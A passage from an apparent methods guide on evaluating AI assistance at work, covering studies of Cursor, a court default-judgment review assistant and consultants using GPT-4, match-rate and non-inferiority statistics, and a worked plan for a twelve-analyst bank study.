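Warnings from an automatic checking tool rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. Both increases lasted longer.

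These figures measure a project's output, not the time anyone spent on a task. A project that adds fewer lines may have less left to build. Novelty may explain part of the early burst, but the burst could have faded for at least four other reasons.

One is that complicated code takes longer to change. He and colleagues estimated how a project's complexity in one month affects the number of lines it adds in the next. By their coefficients, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the next month's lines by about 22%, which is far too little to cancel the early gain. They calculate that complexity would have to roughly triple to do so, which they consider unlikely.

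Another possibility is that developers stopped using Cursor. The researchers identified adopters by an optional Cursor settings file in the project, which shows that someone tried Cursor but not that anyone kept using it. Suppose 100 projects each produce 50% more with Cursor, and 80 of them drop it after two months. The average gain falls to 10%, even though the other 20 projects still produce 50% more. Consistent with this explanation, output was still higher in months when developers updated their Cursor settings. But developers update settings when they are busy with a project, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of continued use.

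The timing of adoption may also exaggerate the first month's gain. Adding the settings file is a commit, so every adopting project was active that month, while some comparison projects may have been idle. When He and colleagues kept only months with at least one commit, then only those with at least ten, the pattern remained but was weaker. Developers might also try a new tool just as they begin a large piece of work, which would produce a burst of code followed by a quieter period, with or without AI.

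Finally, developers on the comparison projects could use other AI tools without leaving any trace, and more of them may have done so over time. Cursor's measured advantage would then shrink even if Cursor helped its users as much as before.

An employer can investigate some of these explanations more easily because it can log which analysts still open the tool and on which cases. If the average time saved shrinks because fewer analysts use the tool, the employer needs to find out why they stopped. If it shrinks among analysts who use the tool on every case, either the tool has become less helpful to them or they have become better at working without it. The main estimate should still compare all the cases on which analysts could use the AI with all those on which they could not. Counting only the cases on which they chose to use it would be misleading, since they may reserve it for cases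 that suit it.

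## Default judgments in Los Angeles and what matching decisions show

Counting matching decisions can miss errors. A tool could have matched a Los Angeles court on every one of 188 debt cases and still have been wrong on many of them. Yet researchers who time people with and without an AI tool often check quality this way, and if nearly all the decisions match, they conclude that the time saving did no harm.

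When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company suing can ask for a *default judgment*, an uncontested ruling in its favour. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond. Court staff check as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. They have about four minutes per case to confirm that it meets more than a dozen legal requirements, such as that the company sued within four years of the last payment.

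Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases brought by companies that buy old debts. The court had granted judgment in all of them. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented any judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and in 32% the company should have corrected its paperwork first. The researchers drew about half of the cases from requests for judgment rather than from granted judgments, so their selection method alone does not explain why the court had approved every case.

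A tool that always recommended "grant" would have matched all 188 decisions, including the court's mistakes, while a perfect reviewer would have matched at most 96% of them.

### Building a reference standard

Worledge and colleagues used law students' judgments as the reference standard instead of assuming that the court's past decisions were correct. They worked with judges and court attorneys to write guidelines for seven requirements, and trained the students to apply them. Three students judged each case independently, and the majority view on each requirement became the standard. The students spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each case, more than three times as long as court staff.

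Before adding the third student's judgments, the researchers measured how often two students agreed. On the five requirements where anyone found a defect, agreement ranged from 88% to 97%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two people who approve nearly everything will usually agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

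One requirement concerns the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. The students agreed on 92% of cases, but kappa was only 0.50. Two people who each approved about 91% of cases at random would agree on 84% of them, so the students' agreement was halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Kappa can also be lower where agreement is higher. The students agreed about the record of who had owned the debt in 97% of cases (kappa 0.65) and about the debtor's address in 95% (kappa 0.77). They approved every case on the last two requirements, so agreement was 100% but kappa can't be calculated. Nobody knows whether they would have agreed about a real defect in either requirement.

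A majority vote corrects a mistake made by one person but not one shared by two. Some of the errors Worledge and colleagues later counted may therefore be errors in the reference standard.

### Sixty-six law students

The researchers then built an AI assistant with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It recommends a finding on whether each requirement is satisfied and cites the relevant passages in the case file. They randomly assigned 66 other law students to review cases either with or without the assistant, so each student worked in only one condition. The two groups worked in different rooms and did not know about each other's conditions, so the unaided students could not react to being denied an AI.

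After 80 minutes of training, each student was supposed to review 12 randomly assigned cases, with up to ten minutes for each. That would make 792 reviews, but the analysis includes only 408 (204 from each group), and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly, a relative gain of 6.0%. They took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49, or 25.9% less time. Both p-values are tiny, and probably too small because each student contributed several reviews, but the differences are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

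The accuracy figures need a comparison that the paper doesn't make. The published rates imply roughly these totals across all seven requirements:

| | Without AI | With AI | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 89) | 67 | 75 | 0 |
| Satisfied requirements wrongly rejected (of 1,339) | 145 | 77 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% | 94% |

About 94% of the requirements were satisfied, so someone who approved every one without opening a file would have been as accurate as the students with the AI. Accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish useful review from no review. The students with the AI did better work than those without it, finding eight more defects and raising about 68 fewer false alarms. Most of their gain in accuracy came from the reduction in false alarms.

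There is little evidence on the most harmful mistakes, because only 11 of the 204 reviews involved a case with a defect serious enough to prevent judgment. Unaided students caught 8 of these defects and students with the AI caught 9. The improvement was much larger where the company had asked for too much money, which unaided students caught in 11 of 18 reviews and students with the AI caught in 17 of 18.

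If a student ran out of time, the software marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. That would usually have been correct, so a slow reviewer could miss a defect and still score well. This default probably affected few reviews, since even unaided students averaged less than six minutes per case.

The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Students caught most of its mistakes, but for each requirement they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that an unaided student had judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from the assistant's correct recommendations. On six of the seven requirements, students with the AI were slightly more accurate than the AI alone. This suggests that they were not just copying it, although the difference was not statistically significant.

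As in Colorado, the unaided participants did better than the historical baseline, rejecting more of the defective cases. They had an explicit checklist and more time than court staff, so the experiment doesn't show how much the assistant would help staff who have four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court to find out.

### When matched decisions mislead

Matching decisions limit how much accuracy can differ with and without AI. Suppose a team decides 100 cases once with AI and once without, and 90 of the decisions match. In each matched case, both decisions are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the other ten and can be at most 10 percentage points in either direction. If all 100 match, the assisted and unaided decisions are equally accurate, but that accuracy could be 95% or 55%.

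A high match rate is reassuring if the unaided work is known to be good and the cases are a fair test. Several things can raise the rate without making either set of decisions better.

People and tools can make the same errors. If two reviewers each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on 100% but be right on only 90%. An AI trained on an office's past decisions is likely to learn the office's mistakes along with its good judgment.

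Anchoring can go unnoticed too, because copying the AI and checking it carefully lead to the same decisions when the AI is right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a study of 20 cases has a 36% chance of containing none of its mistakes. Planted errors, as in the phishing trial, avoid this problem.

Easy cases raise the match rate because almost anyone would decide them correctly. If 80 of 100 cases are obvious and all 80 match, an overall match rate of 90% means that only half of the 20 difficult cases match, which is no better than tossing a coin.

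Rare positives have a similar effect. If 4% of cases have a major defect, as in Los Angeles, a sample of 40 will contain one or two such cases on average, and about one sample in five will contain none. A team could match on all 40 without seeing a major defect, the kind of case that matters most.

Broad categories can hide disagreements. Two reviewers might both grant a judgment, one for $5,000 and the other for $4,000 because the company had claimed too much interest. A study that records only "grant" or "reject" would count this as a match, even though the $1,000 difference matters a great deal to the debtor.

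A match doesn't show why either reviewer made the decision. One may have found the date of the last payment in a sworn statement, while the other accepted the date in the company's complaint. Their decisions match on this case, but the second reviewer will approve the next one in which the complaint gives a false date.

### Similar accuracy with less evidence

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether AI changes how much evidence people require before they say yes. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people worked alone. Others saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time, and some of these groups also got explanations or a way to explore alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence with AI but got no recommendation.

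The researchers used *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people tell yes cases from no cases and how readily they say yes. Suppose half of all cases are defective. One reviewer flags 80% of the defective cases and 20% of the sound ones. Another flags 90% and 30%. Both are right 80% of the time, but the second needs less evidence to flag a case. The threshold is:

- *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

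Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The first reviewer's threshold is 0 and the second's is −0.38. A lower threshold means the reviewer requires less evidence.

Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. But thresholds were 0.19 lower among people who saw only a recommendation than among those who worked alone, and 0.34 lower among people who also saw an explanation. People who saw only a recommendation were also the fastest, at 28.9 seconds per decision, compared with 48.5 for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation. If Benk and Miller had measured only speed and accuracy, the plain recommendation would have looked best, and they would have missed the change in the kinds of mistakes people made.

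It is less clear that the change was harmful. The baseline threshold was high (1.16), so people were probably rejecting many themes that were present, and some may have needed to say yes more often. Whether a lower threshold is good depends on which mistake is worse. A reviewer who accepts debt claims on weaker evidence will approve more invalid ones. Flagging emails on weaker evidence will catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

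The evidence on the group without recommendations is also weaker than Benk and Miller suggest. They say its threshold was similar to that of people working alone, because the difference of 0.09 was not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.21 to a rise of 0.03. That range includes the fall they found in the group that saw only a recommendation. The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so professionals may respond differently.

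### What forty matches can rule out

Suppose a team decides 40 cases with and without an AI tool, and all 40 decisions match. The true mismatch rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss something uncommon. If the true rate were 7.2%, the chance of seeing no mismatches in 40 cases would be 5% (0.928 multiplied by itself 40 times). The general formula after *n* matches and no mismatches is:

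- upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

So the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 7.2%. This is a one-sided limit, which Julious and Campbell (2012) say in *Tutorial in Biostatistics* is often what people want for rare events. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 8.8%.

Since accuracy can't fall by more than the mismatch rate, the team has also ruled out a fall of more than 7.2 percentage points. With no mismatches, the team would need 59 matches to rule out a fall of more than 5 points this way, and 299 to rule out a fall of more than 1 point.

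These limits apply to cases like those in the sample. If only two of the 40 cases had a major defect and both matched, the upper limit on the mismatch rate for such cases would be 78%. The formula also assumes the cases are independent, so the limit doesn't extend to other analysts if one person decided all 40.

### Testing whether accuracy stayed high enough

When decisions do not all match, researchers often run an ordinary significance test on accuracy, find no significant difference and conclude that the tool did no harm. Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the claim was based on a non-significant test for a difference.

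Axelsson (2025) explains the alternative in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*. It resembles the earlier rule for deciding whether a time saving has settled. Before the study begins, the researcher chooses a *margin*, the largest acceptable difference. A *non-inferiority test* checks whether the new method is worse by less than the margin, if it is worse at all. An *equivalence test* checks whether the two methods differ by less than the margin in either direction. An employer testing an AI tool usually needs only non-inferiority, because higher accuracy would not be a problem.

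With a margin of 5 percentage points, some possible results would be:

| 90% interval for the change in accuracy with AI | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to +3 points | Yes | Yes |
| −3 to +9 points | Yes | No |
| −4 to −1 points | Yes | Yes |
| −9 to +4 points | Not shown | Not shown |

In the third row, accuracy has almost certainly fallen, but by an amount the researcher had decided to accept. Researchers often misreport the last row as "no difference". A 90% interval is appropriate because it leaves 5% on each side, which matches a one-sided test at the 5% level.

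The number of cases needed can be surprisingly large. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, an online tool for planning medical trials, uses a formula that gives the following result if accuracy is really 90% in both conditions, the margin is 5 points, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority:

- *n* = 6.18 × (90 × 10 + 90 × 10) ÷ 5² ≈ 445 independent cases in each condition

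The 6.18 comes from the 5% error rate and the 80% chance of success. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the number of cases needed to about 1,780. Showing equivalence within 5 points would take about 617 cases in each condition, using the method in a UC Davis Health worked example.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) shows how demanding a 5-point margin is. The researchers asked 450 people to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the German law each post broke. A third had no AI assistance, a third saw one recommended law and a reason for it, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws.

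When the AI was correct, 86.7% of people who saw the single recommendation chose the right law, compared with 82.0% of those who saw arguments. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), but the equivalence test did not show that the two rates were similar either. The figures imply a 90% interval for the difference, from about 12 points lower with the arguments to 2 points higher. Sekwenz and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive.

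The study had almost no chance of demonstrating equivalence. With 150 people in each group and accuracy of about 85%, the interval extends nearly 7 points either way, so it would not have fitted inside a 5-point margin even if the two groups had been equally accurate.

The groups differed much more when the AI was wrong. Only 46% of people with the single recommendation chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments. When the AI was correct, people with the single recommendation were faster, taking a median of 204 seconds compared with 236 for those who saw arguments. If the researchers had tested only correct AI output, the single recommendation would have looked like the better tool. The researchers also scored people's written reasons and found no clear difference between the groups.

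### Using the same cases twice

The figure of 445 assumes that the errors in the two conditions are unrelated, as they would be with different cases. If the same cases are decided in both conditions, and accuracy is really equal, the number needed is roughly:

- *n* = 6.18 × mismatch rate ÷ margin²

With an 18% mismatch rate, this again gives 445. With an 8% rate, it gives about 198, because matched cases can't contribute to a difference in accuracy. A high match rate is useful here, unless it comes from people remembering their earlier decisions.

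It also reduces the work of building a reference standard. To compare the two conditions, experts need to establish the correct answer only for the mismatched cases, which would be about 16 of the 198. They would still need to check a random sample of the matched cases to find out whether accuracy was good.

Worledge and colleagues checked their assistant for bias by repeating 155 case files with the defendants' names changed to suggest different races and genders. Average accuracy never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points, and every comparison passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. A sample of 155 files was enough because changing only the name rarely changed the AI's answer.

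### Three ways to pass the test too easily

The margin has to reflect how serious a mistake would be, and the researcher has to choose it before seeing the data. Otherwise, they can always pick one that the result satisfies. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, instead of a round number.

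Axelsson also warns that a badly run study makes two methods look alike. If half the analysts never open the AI tool, their accuracy will be about the same in both conditions, and the study may pass a non-inferiority test without having tested the tool. Careless grading can have the same effect, since random mistakes in the reference standard make any real difference harder to detect.

The third problem is the standard of comparison. Non-inferiority is useful only if the existing method is known to be good. A tool could approve every case and still be non-inferior to the Los Angeles court's past decisions. The standard can also fall gradually. If an employer compares each new version of a tool only with the previous one and accepts a loss of up to 5 points each time, accuracy could fall by nearly 15 points over three updates. Comparing each version with the original unaided standard would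 prevent this.

### Pricing an extra error

A tool may save time and also cause more errors, and an employer then has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo proposes a *break-even defect cost*, the cost of an error at which the time saved is exactly cancelled out:

- break-even cost = minutes saved per case ÷ extra errors per case

Lijo applies it to a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Some consultants got GPT-4, one of the best models of the time, and others got GPT-4 with a short overview of how to write prompts. On product development tasks that suited the AI, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced better work than those without it.

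The researchers also designed a task to mislead the AI. Consultants had to recommend a brand strategy from a spreadsheet and interview notes. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the AI handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews.

| | Correct | Average minutes | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | |
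| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 | 49 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and the prompting overview | 60.0% | 26.2 | 47 minutes |

Consultants with GPT-4 and the overview saved 11.5 minutes but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The AI was therefore worth using on this task only if an extra wrong recommendation took less than about 47 minutes to correct (11.5 ÷ 0.245). If correcting it took a full eight-hour day, each use of the AI would add about 106 minutes of work on average, after subtracting the time saved.

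Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The results fit that explanation, since the consultants who had the prompting overview were the fastest and the least accurate.

We cannot apply the 47-minute figure to consulting in general, because the researchers chose a task on which they expected the AI to fail. The study also used GPT-4, which is very old by current standards. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a later experiment in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked faster with AI and received grades about a third of a standard deviation higher. When a tool improves both speed and accuracy, as the Los Angeles assistant did, users do not have to trade one for the other.

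If a study finds little or no change in accuracy, the break-even point is very uncertain because the calculation divides by a number close to zero. If a tool saves 20 minutes per case and all 40 test cases match, the best estimate is that it causes no extra errors, so it is worth using however long an error takes to fix. But the data are also consistent with as many as 7.2 extra errors per 100 cases, which puts the break-even point at about 4.6 hours per error. An employer whose errors take an hour to fix can adopt the tool with some confidence, but one whose errors take a week to fix needs a larger study.

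The same calculation can set the margin for a non-inferiority test. If a tool saves 15 minutes per case and each error wastes ten hours, the employer breaks even at 2.5 extra errors per 100 cases, so the margin should be no wider than 2.5 points. With a 5-point margin, a tool could pass the test while losing twice as much time as it saves.

Different errors may need different weights. Wrongly rejecting a valid debt claim means some extra paperwork for the company, while wrongly granting an invalid one can lead to deductions from the debtor's wages. The court would save reviewing time in both cases, but the debtor would bear most of the harm from a wrongful judgment, so a calculation based only on the court's time would give that error far too little weight.

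## A worked plan for a twelve-analyst study

A hypothetical bank has 12 analysts who investigate payments that its software has flagged as unusual. For each case, an analyst spends about 40 minutes reading the customer's records and classifying the payment as legitimate or suspicious. The bank is considering an AI tool that gathers the records, suggests a classification and gives reasons. The bank wants to know how much time the tool would save and whether the analysts would make more mistakes.

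The researchers choose 40 cases that none of the 12 analysts has worked on. The cases are all closed, so a wrong answer can't harm a customer. Two outside experts independently classify each case, and a third settles any disagreement. The final classifications are the reference standard.

### Who does which cases

The researchers split the cases into two sets of 20, matched on type and apparent difficulty. They then draw lots to put three analysts in each of four groups.

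| Group | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (three analysts) | Set A without AI | Set B with AI |
| 2 (three analysts) | Set A with AI | Set B without AI |
| 3 (three analysts) | Set B without AI | Set A with AI |
| 4 (three analysts) | Set B with AI | Set A without AI |

Six analysts do each case with the AI and six do it without, so a hard case slows the work in both conditions. No analyst sees a case twice, and half the team starts with the AI and the other half without it.

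The study software should set each analyst's condition automatically. Johnson and colleagues used the same four-group layout and found from a recording that one of their 24 participants had used the tools in the wrong order. They corrected the records, which left groups of six, seven, five and six.

Each period has four half-day sessions with five cases in each. Before the first period, each analyst does a run-in of 20 other cases, ten with the AI and ten without. The assisted cases take about 30 minutes each, so the run-in includes about five hours with the AI. The drawback is that even the analysts who start unaided have already used the AI a little. Including the run-in and a few extra cases for testing the AI's mistakes, the study takes about 40 hours of each analyst's time.

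### Switching every half-day instead

Four sessions per condition give a poor view of how the saving changes with use. To follow it for longer, the bank could run a *switchback* experiment, in which each analyst switches conditions many times in short blocks. For six weeks, each analyst would work five half-days a week with the AI and five without, on ordinary incoming cases. The researchers would draw a separate random order for each analyst every week, such as:

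| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1, morning | AI | – | AI | AI | – |
| Analyst 1, afternoon | – | – | AI | – | AI |
| Analyst 2, morning | – | AI | – | – | AI |
| Analyst 2, afternoon | AI | AI | – | AI | – |

*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes designs of this kind, in which each person follows their own random schedule. A fixed schedule is riskier because it can coincide with a regular cycle in the work, a problem that *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) discusses. If everyone used the AI in the mornings and the easiest cases arrived overnight, the AI would appear to speed up analysts more than it does.

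Researchers often assume both that earlier conditions no longer affect an analyst's work and that the tool's effect stays the same over time. Jiang and Ding (2025) separate these assumptions in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*. With short blocks, the researchers can drop the second assumption, because every week contains its own comparison. But they rely more on the first, because analysts keep returning to unaided work soon after using the AI.

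Short blocks therefore suit a tool whose gains are likely to change over weeks and whose carryover fades within an hour or two. The researchers can then discard the first case after each switch. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) advises making each block about as long as the carryover lasts. If carryover lasts for days, half-day blocks would mix the effects of the two conditions, and the two-period plan is better because it has only one switch. Neither plan removes permanent carryover.

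*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* describes a slower version of switching in live work. Eleven radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months, with AI results visible for two months and hidden for the other two. Average reading time was 13.3 seconds with the AI and 14.8 without it. Such long blocks allow few switches, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the difference.

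The bank's six-week version would cover about 3,600 cases, far too many for experts to classify twice, so they would have to check a random sample. The researchers also couldn't safely plant AI errors in live cases. Since the bank cares about mistakes as well as speed, the two-period plan is the better first study. If the tool does well, the bank can then use switching blocks during a trial rollout.

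### The model for working time

The researchers analyse the logarithm of the minutes spent on each case:

- log(minutes) = analyst + case + *b* × AI + *r* × AI + *p* × period + *s* × session + *c* × (AI × session) + noise

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| analyst | This analyst's usual speed |
| case | How long this case tends to take, whoever does it |
| *b* × AI | The average effect of the AI ("AI" is 1 with the tool and 0 without it) |
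| *r* × AI | How far this analyst's own response to the AI differs from the average |
| *p* × period | The change in speed from the first period to the second, in both conditions |
| *s* × session | The change in speed from one session to the next within a period, in both conditions |
| *c* × (AI × session) | The change in the AI's effect from one session to the next |
| noise | Everything else, such as a distraction or a lucky search |

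Logarithms turn proportional changes into sums. If *b* is −0.30, the AI multiplies the typical time by e^−0.30, or 0.74, a saving of 26%. The researchers number the four sessions −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 so that *b* is the average effect over all four.

This is a *mixed model*. It estimates one number each for *b*, *p*, *s* and *c*, but treats the analysts, the cases and the analysts' individual responses as samples from larger populations. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that researchers need to treat the cases this way to draw conclusions about new cases.

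The AI may also help more with some cases than with others. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists saved about 2 seconds when the AI found nothing abnormal, but no measurable time when it found something. The researchers can account for this by letting the estimated effect of the AI vary by case as well.

The model has no term for carryover. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments: Review of the State of Analysis* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024), a follow-up to the earlier review by Vegas and colleagues, found that researchers had modelled carryover in only about 3% of 67 crossover experiments. Adding a term would not help here, because a study with two orders can't separate carryover from other effects that would produce the same pattern in the data. The researchers instead use the formula given earlier to state how much carryover could change the result.

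### How small a saving the study can detect

The precision depends mostly on two spreads, both measured on the log scale. Suppose the AI's effect varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the average saving is 25%, an analyst one standard deviation better than average saves 44% and an analyst one standard deviation worse takes about 1% longer with the AI than without it. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A case that typically takes 40 minutes would then often take anywhere from 24 to 66 minutes.

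With 12 analysts and 20 cases in each condition, the standard error of *b* is:

- √(0.3² ÷ 12 + 2 × 0.5² ÷ (12 × 20)) = √(0.0075 + 0.0021) ≈ 0.098

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is 0.274 on the log scale, or a 24% reduction in time.

| Analysts | Cases per condition, each | Standard error | Smallest reduction detectable |
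|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 0.098 | 24% |
| 12 | 40 | 0.092 | 23% |
| 12 | Unlimited | 0.087 | 22% |
| 24 | 10 | 0.076 | 19% |
| 24 | 20 | 0.069 | 18% |

Doubling the number of cases per analyst barely helps, because more than three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from differences in how analysts respond to the AI. Spreading the original number of cases across twice as many analysts, so that each handles ten per condition, helps much more. To detect a 10% reduction, the bank would need about 80 analysts, each handling 20 cases per condition.

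If the researchers left *r* out of the model, the standard error would appear to be 0.046, less than half its correct value. The model would then treat an analyst's 20 assisted cases as 20 independent tests of the AI, although they all reflect the same person's response to it.

The assumed spreads may be wrong. *Counting the Bandages* reports that the noise in METR's first experiment was about 0.60 without AI and 0.66 with it, even after adjusting for forecasts. A noise level of 0.65 would raise the bank's detectable reduction to about 25%.

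The table also assumes that the AI helps equally with every case. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power* (2024) lists variation in the effect between items as a third source of uncertainty, alongside noise and variation between people. If the AI's effect varies between the bank's cases by 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.103 and the detectable reduction to 25%. Adding analysts wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from having only 40 cases. *Power contours* (2019) makes the same point about psychology experiments.

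The study is much less informative about change over time. The standard error of *c* is about 0.04 per session, if every analyst's saving follows the same trend. Even if the average saving were 26% and the estimated trend were zero, the data would be compatible with a saving that fell from 34% in the first session to 16% in the fourth. The bank therefore could not call 26% the stabilised gain.

The six-week switchback would be more precise. Even if the noise were 0.64 because each case now goes to only one analyst, the margin of error on the total change over the study would be about half as large. But the smallest average reduction it could detect would still be about 22%, despite 150 cases per analyst in each condition, because it has the same 12 people. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that such studies have many observations but relatively few independent assignments.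 The bank's 3,600 cases would come from 720 half-days, and a slow computer or a tired analyst may affect all the cases from the same half-day.

### Intervals from only 12 people

These calculations use the normal distribution, which is too optimistic for so few analysts. A *t* distribution with 11 degrees of freedom accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a spread from 12 people, and using it raises the detectable reduction from 24% to about 26%.

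The method for calculating the interval matters too. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo simulated 1,000 studies in which each of 16 workers did 15 tasks and the AI's effect varied between workers by 0.3. He counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true saving, then did the same with 60 workers.

| Method | 16 workers | 60 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling tasks | 87.8% | 89.0% |
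| Resampling workers | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| Leaving out one worker at a time (jackknife-*t*) | 95.0% | 94.9% |

Resampling tasks ignores that each worker contributes many tasks, so its intervals miss the true value about 12% of the time instead of 5%, and adding workers hardly helps. Resampling whole workers fixes that problem but requires many workers. With 16 workers, only the *jackknife-t* performed as it should.

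To use it, the bank's researchers estimate *b* 12 times, leaving out a different analyst each time. They add up the squared differences between these 12 estimates and their average, multiply the total by 11/12 and take the square root, which gives the standard error. The 95% interval extends 2.20 standard errors on either side of the full estimate.

Lijo's simulation had slightly more workers than the bank does and measured the ratio of means, whereas this model estimates the geometric mean ratio. The researchers should therefore simulate their own design before relying on the method. The method has some theoretical support. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Hansen that this kind of jackknife does not understate the variance on average, even when groups are few and unequal. But *Improved Inference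 for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) found that it can still produce too many false positives when very few groups receive the treatment. The bank's study avoids that weakness because every analyst works in both conditions.

### What the clock counts

The study software starts the clock when an analyst opens a case and stops it when the analyst submits a classification and written reasons. Analysts pause the clock for interruptions. After three minutes without activity, the software prompts the analyst to record whether they were still working, since someone reading a long document may not touch the keyboard.

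Ordinary system records would not measure time accurately enough. Sexauer and Bestler (2022), in *Time Is Money*, took dictation times for about 45,600 head scans from a hospital's records and found a median of 8.9 minutes and a mean of 27.2 minutes. When two radiologists timed themselves on 135 head scans and excluded interruptions, the mean was 14.9 minutes. The recorded time can be too short if a phone call leads a radiologist to save a report early, and far too long if a report is left open overnight.

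Discarding every time above a fixed limit would be a poor remedy. If unaided cases take longer on average, a 60-minute cut-off would remove more unaided cases than assisted ones and shrink the measured time saving.

The bank's tool takes six minutes to prepare a report. The researchers generate each report once, store it and release it after the original delay, so that everyone sees the same report and has a realistic wait. Analysts may work on another case in the meantime, and the clock follows whichever case is on screen. Suppose an analyst requests a report, spends five minutes on another case and one minute watching the progress bar, then takes 18 minutes to finish. The software records:

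- 18 minutes of processing time for this case
- 1 minute of watching
- 5 minutes of processing time for the other case

The elapsed time for the first case is 24 minutes. Watching needs its own entry because the analyst is neither working on the case nor free to do something else. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), people waiting for AI agents said they divided their attention because the agent might finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. If divided attention slows the analyst's work on the other case, the extra time still counts towards the AI condition, because every case in a session has the same condition.

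Other researchers have had to infer attention from messages. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied customer service staff at Alibaba who handled several chats at once. If a worker's next message went to another customer, the researchers counted the time until the worker returned to the first chat as time away. In their example, a nine-minute chat contains four active minutes and five away. METR's study of Claude Code transcripts counted every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message, and counted it only once if several agents were running. Ten-minute windows suit a day of programming but are too coarse for a 30-minute case.

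### Grading and planted errors

The software scores each classification against the reference standard. Two graders, blind to the condition, also rate the written reasons in a common template.

The study will have 240 classifications in each condition. That is well short of the 445 independent cases needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point fall in accuracy, so the bank should expect an inconclusive result unless the AI clearly improves accuracy.

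To test whether analysts catch the AI's mistakes, the researchers add eight cases in which they have changed the AI's report to recommend the wrong classification. Each analyst does four of these cases with the AI and four without, with one placed at random in each session. The unaided attempts show how often analysts get these cases wrong on their own. The researchers leave all eight cases out of the main results because the planted errors would make the AI look worse than it is.

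The errors should be of several kinds. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo planted wrong figures in financial briefs and had an AI model review the briefs. The model caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. People may find different errors easy to catch, but testing them with only one kind could be just as misleading.

With 48 decisions in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points, and somewhat more after allowing for differences between analysts, so the test can detect only serious automation bias. An analyst who catches a planted error may check the next few reports more carefully, which would slightly reduce the measured time saving.

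Before the study, the researchers tell analysts that some AI reports may contain deliberate mistakes, but not how many or where. After it, they show each analyst the planted errors and the correct answers before the analyst returns to live work. Otherwise, someone might remember a false explanation as a real lesson about fraud. The bank also agrees not to use anyone's results in performance reviews.

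### Refusals and unfinished cases

Before drawing lots, the researchers ask every analyst to accept both conditions, with AI and without it, and record how many refuse and why. The people who refuse may be those who gain most from AI, as METR found with developers. Analysts who take part can't hold back particular cases, because the researchers assign every case.

An analyst who resents working without the AI could still work slowly. The researchers can look for this by comparing unaided times with the team's usual times, although a difference could have other causes.

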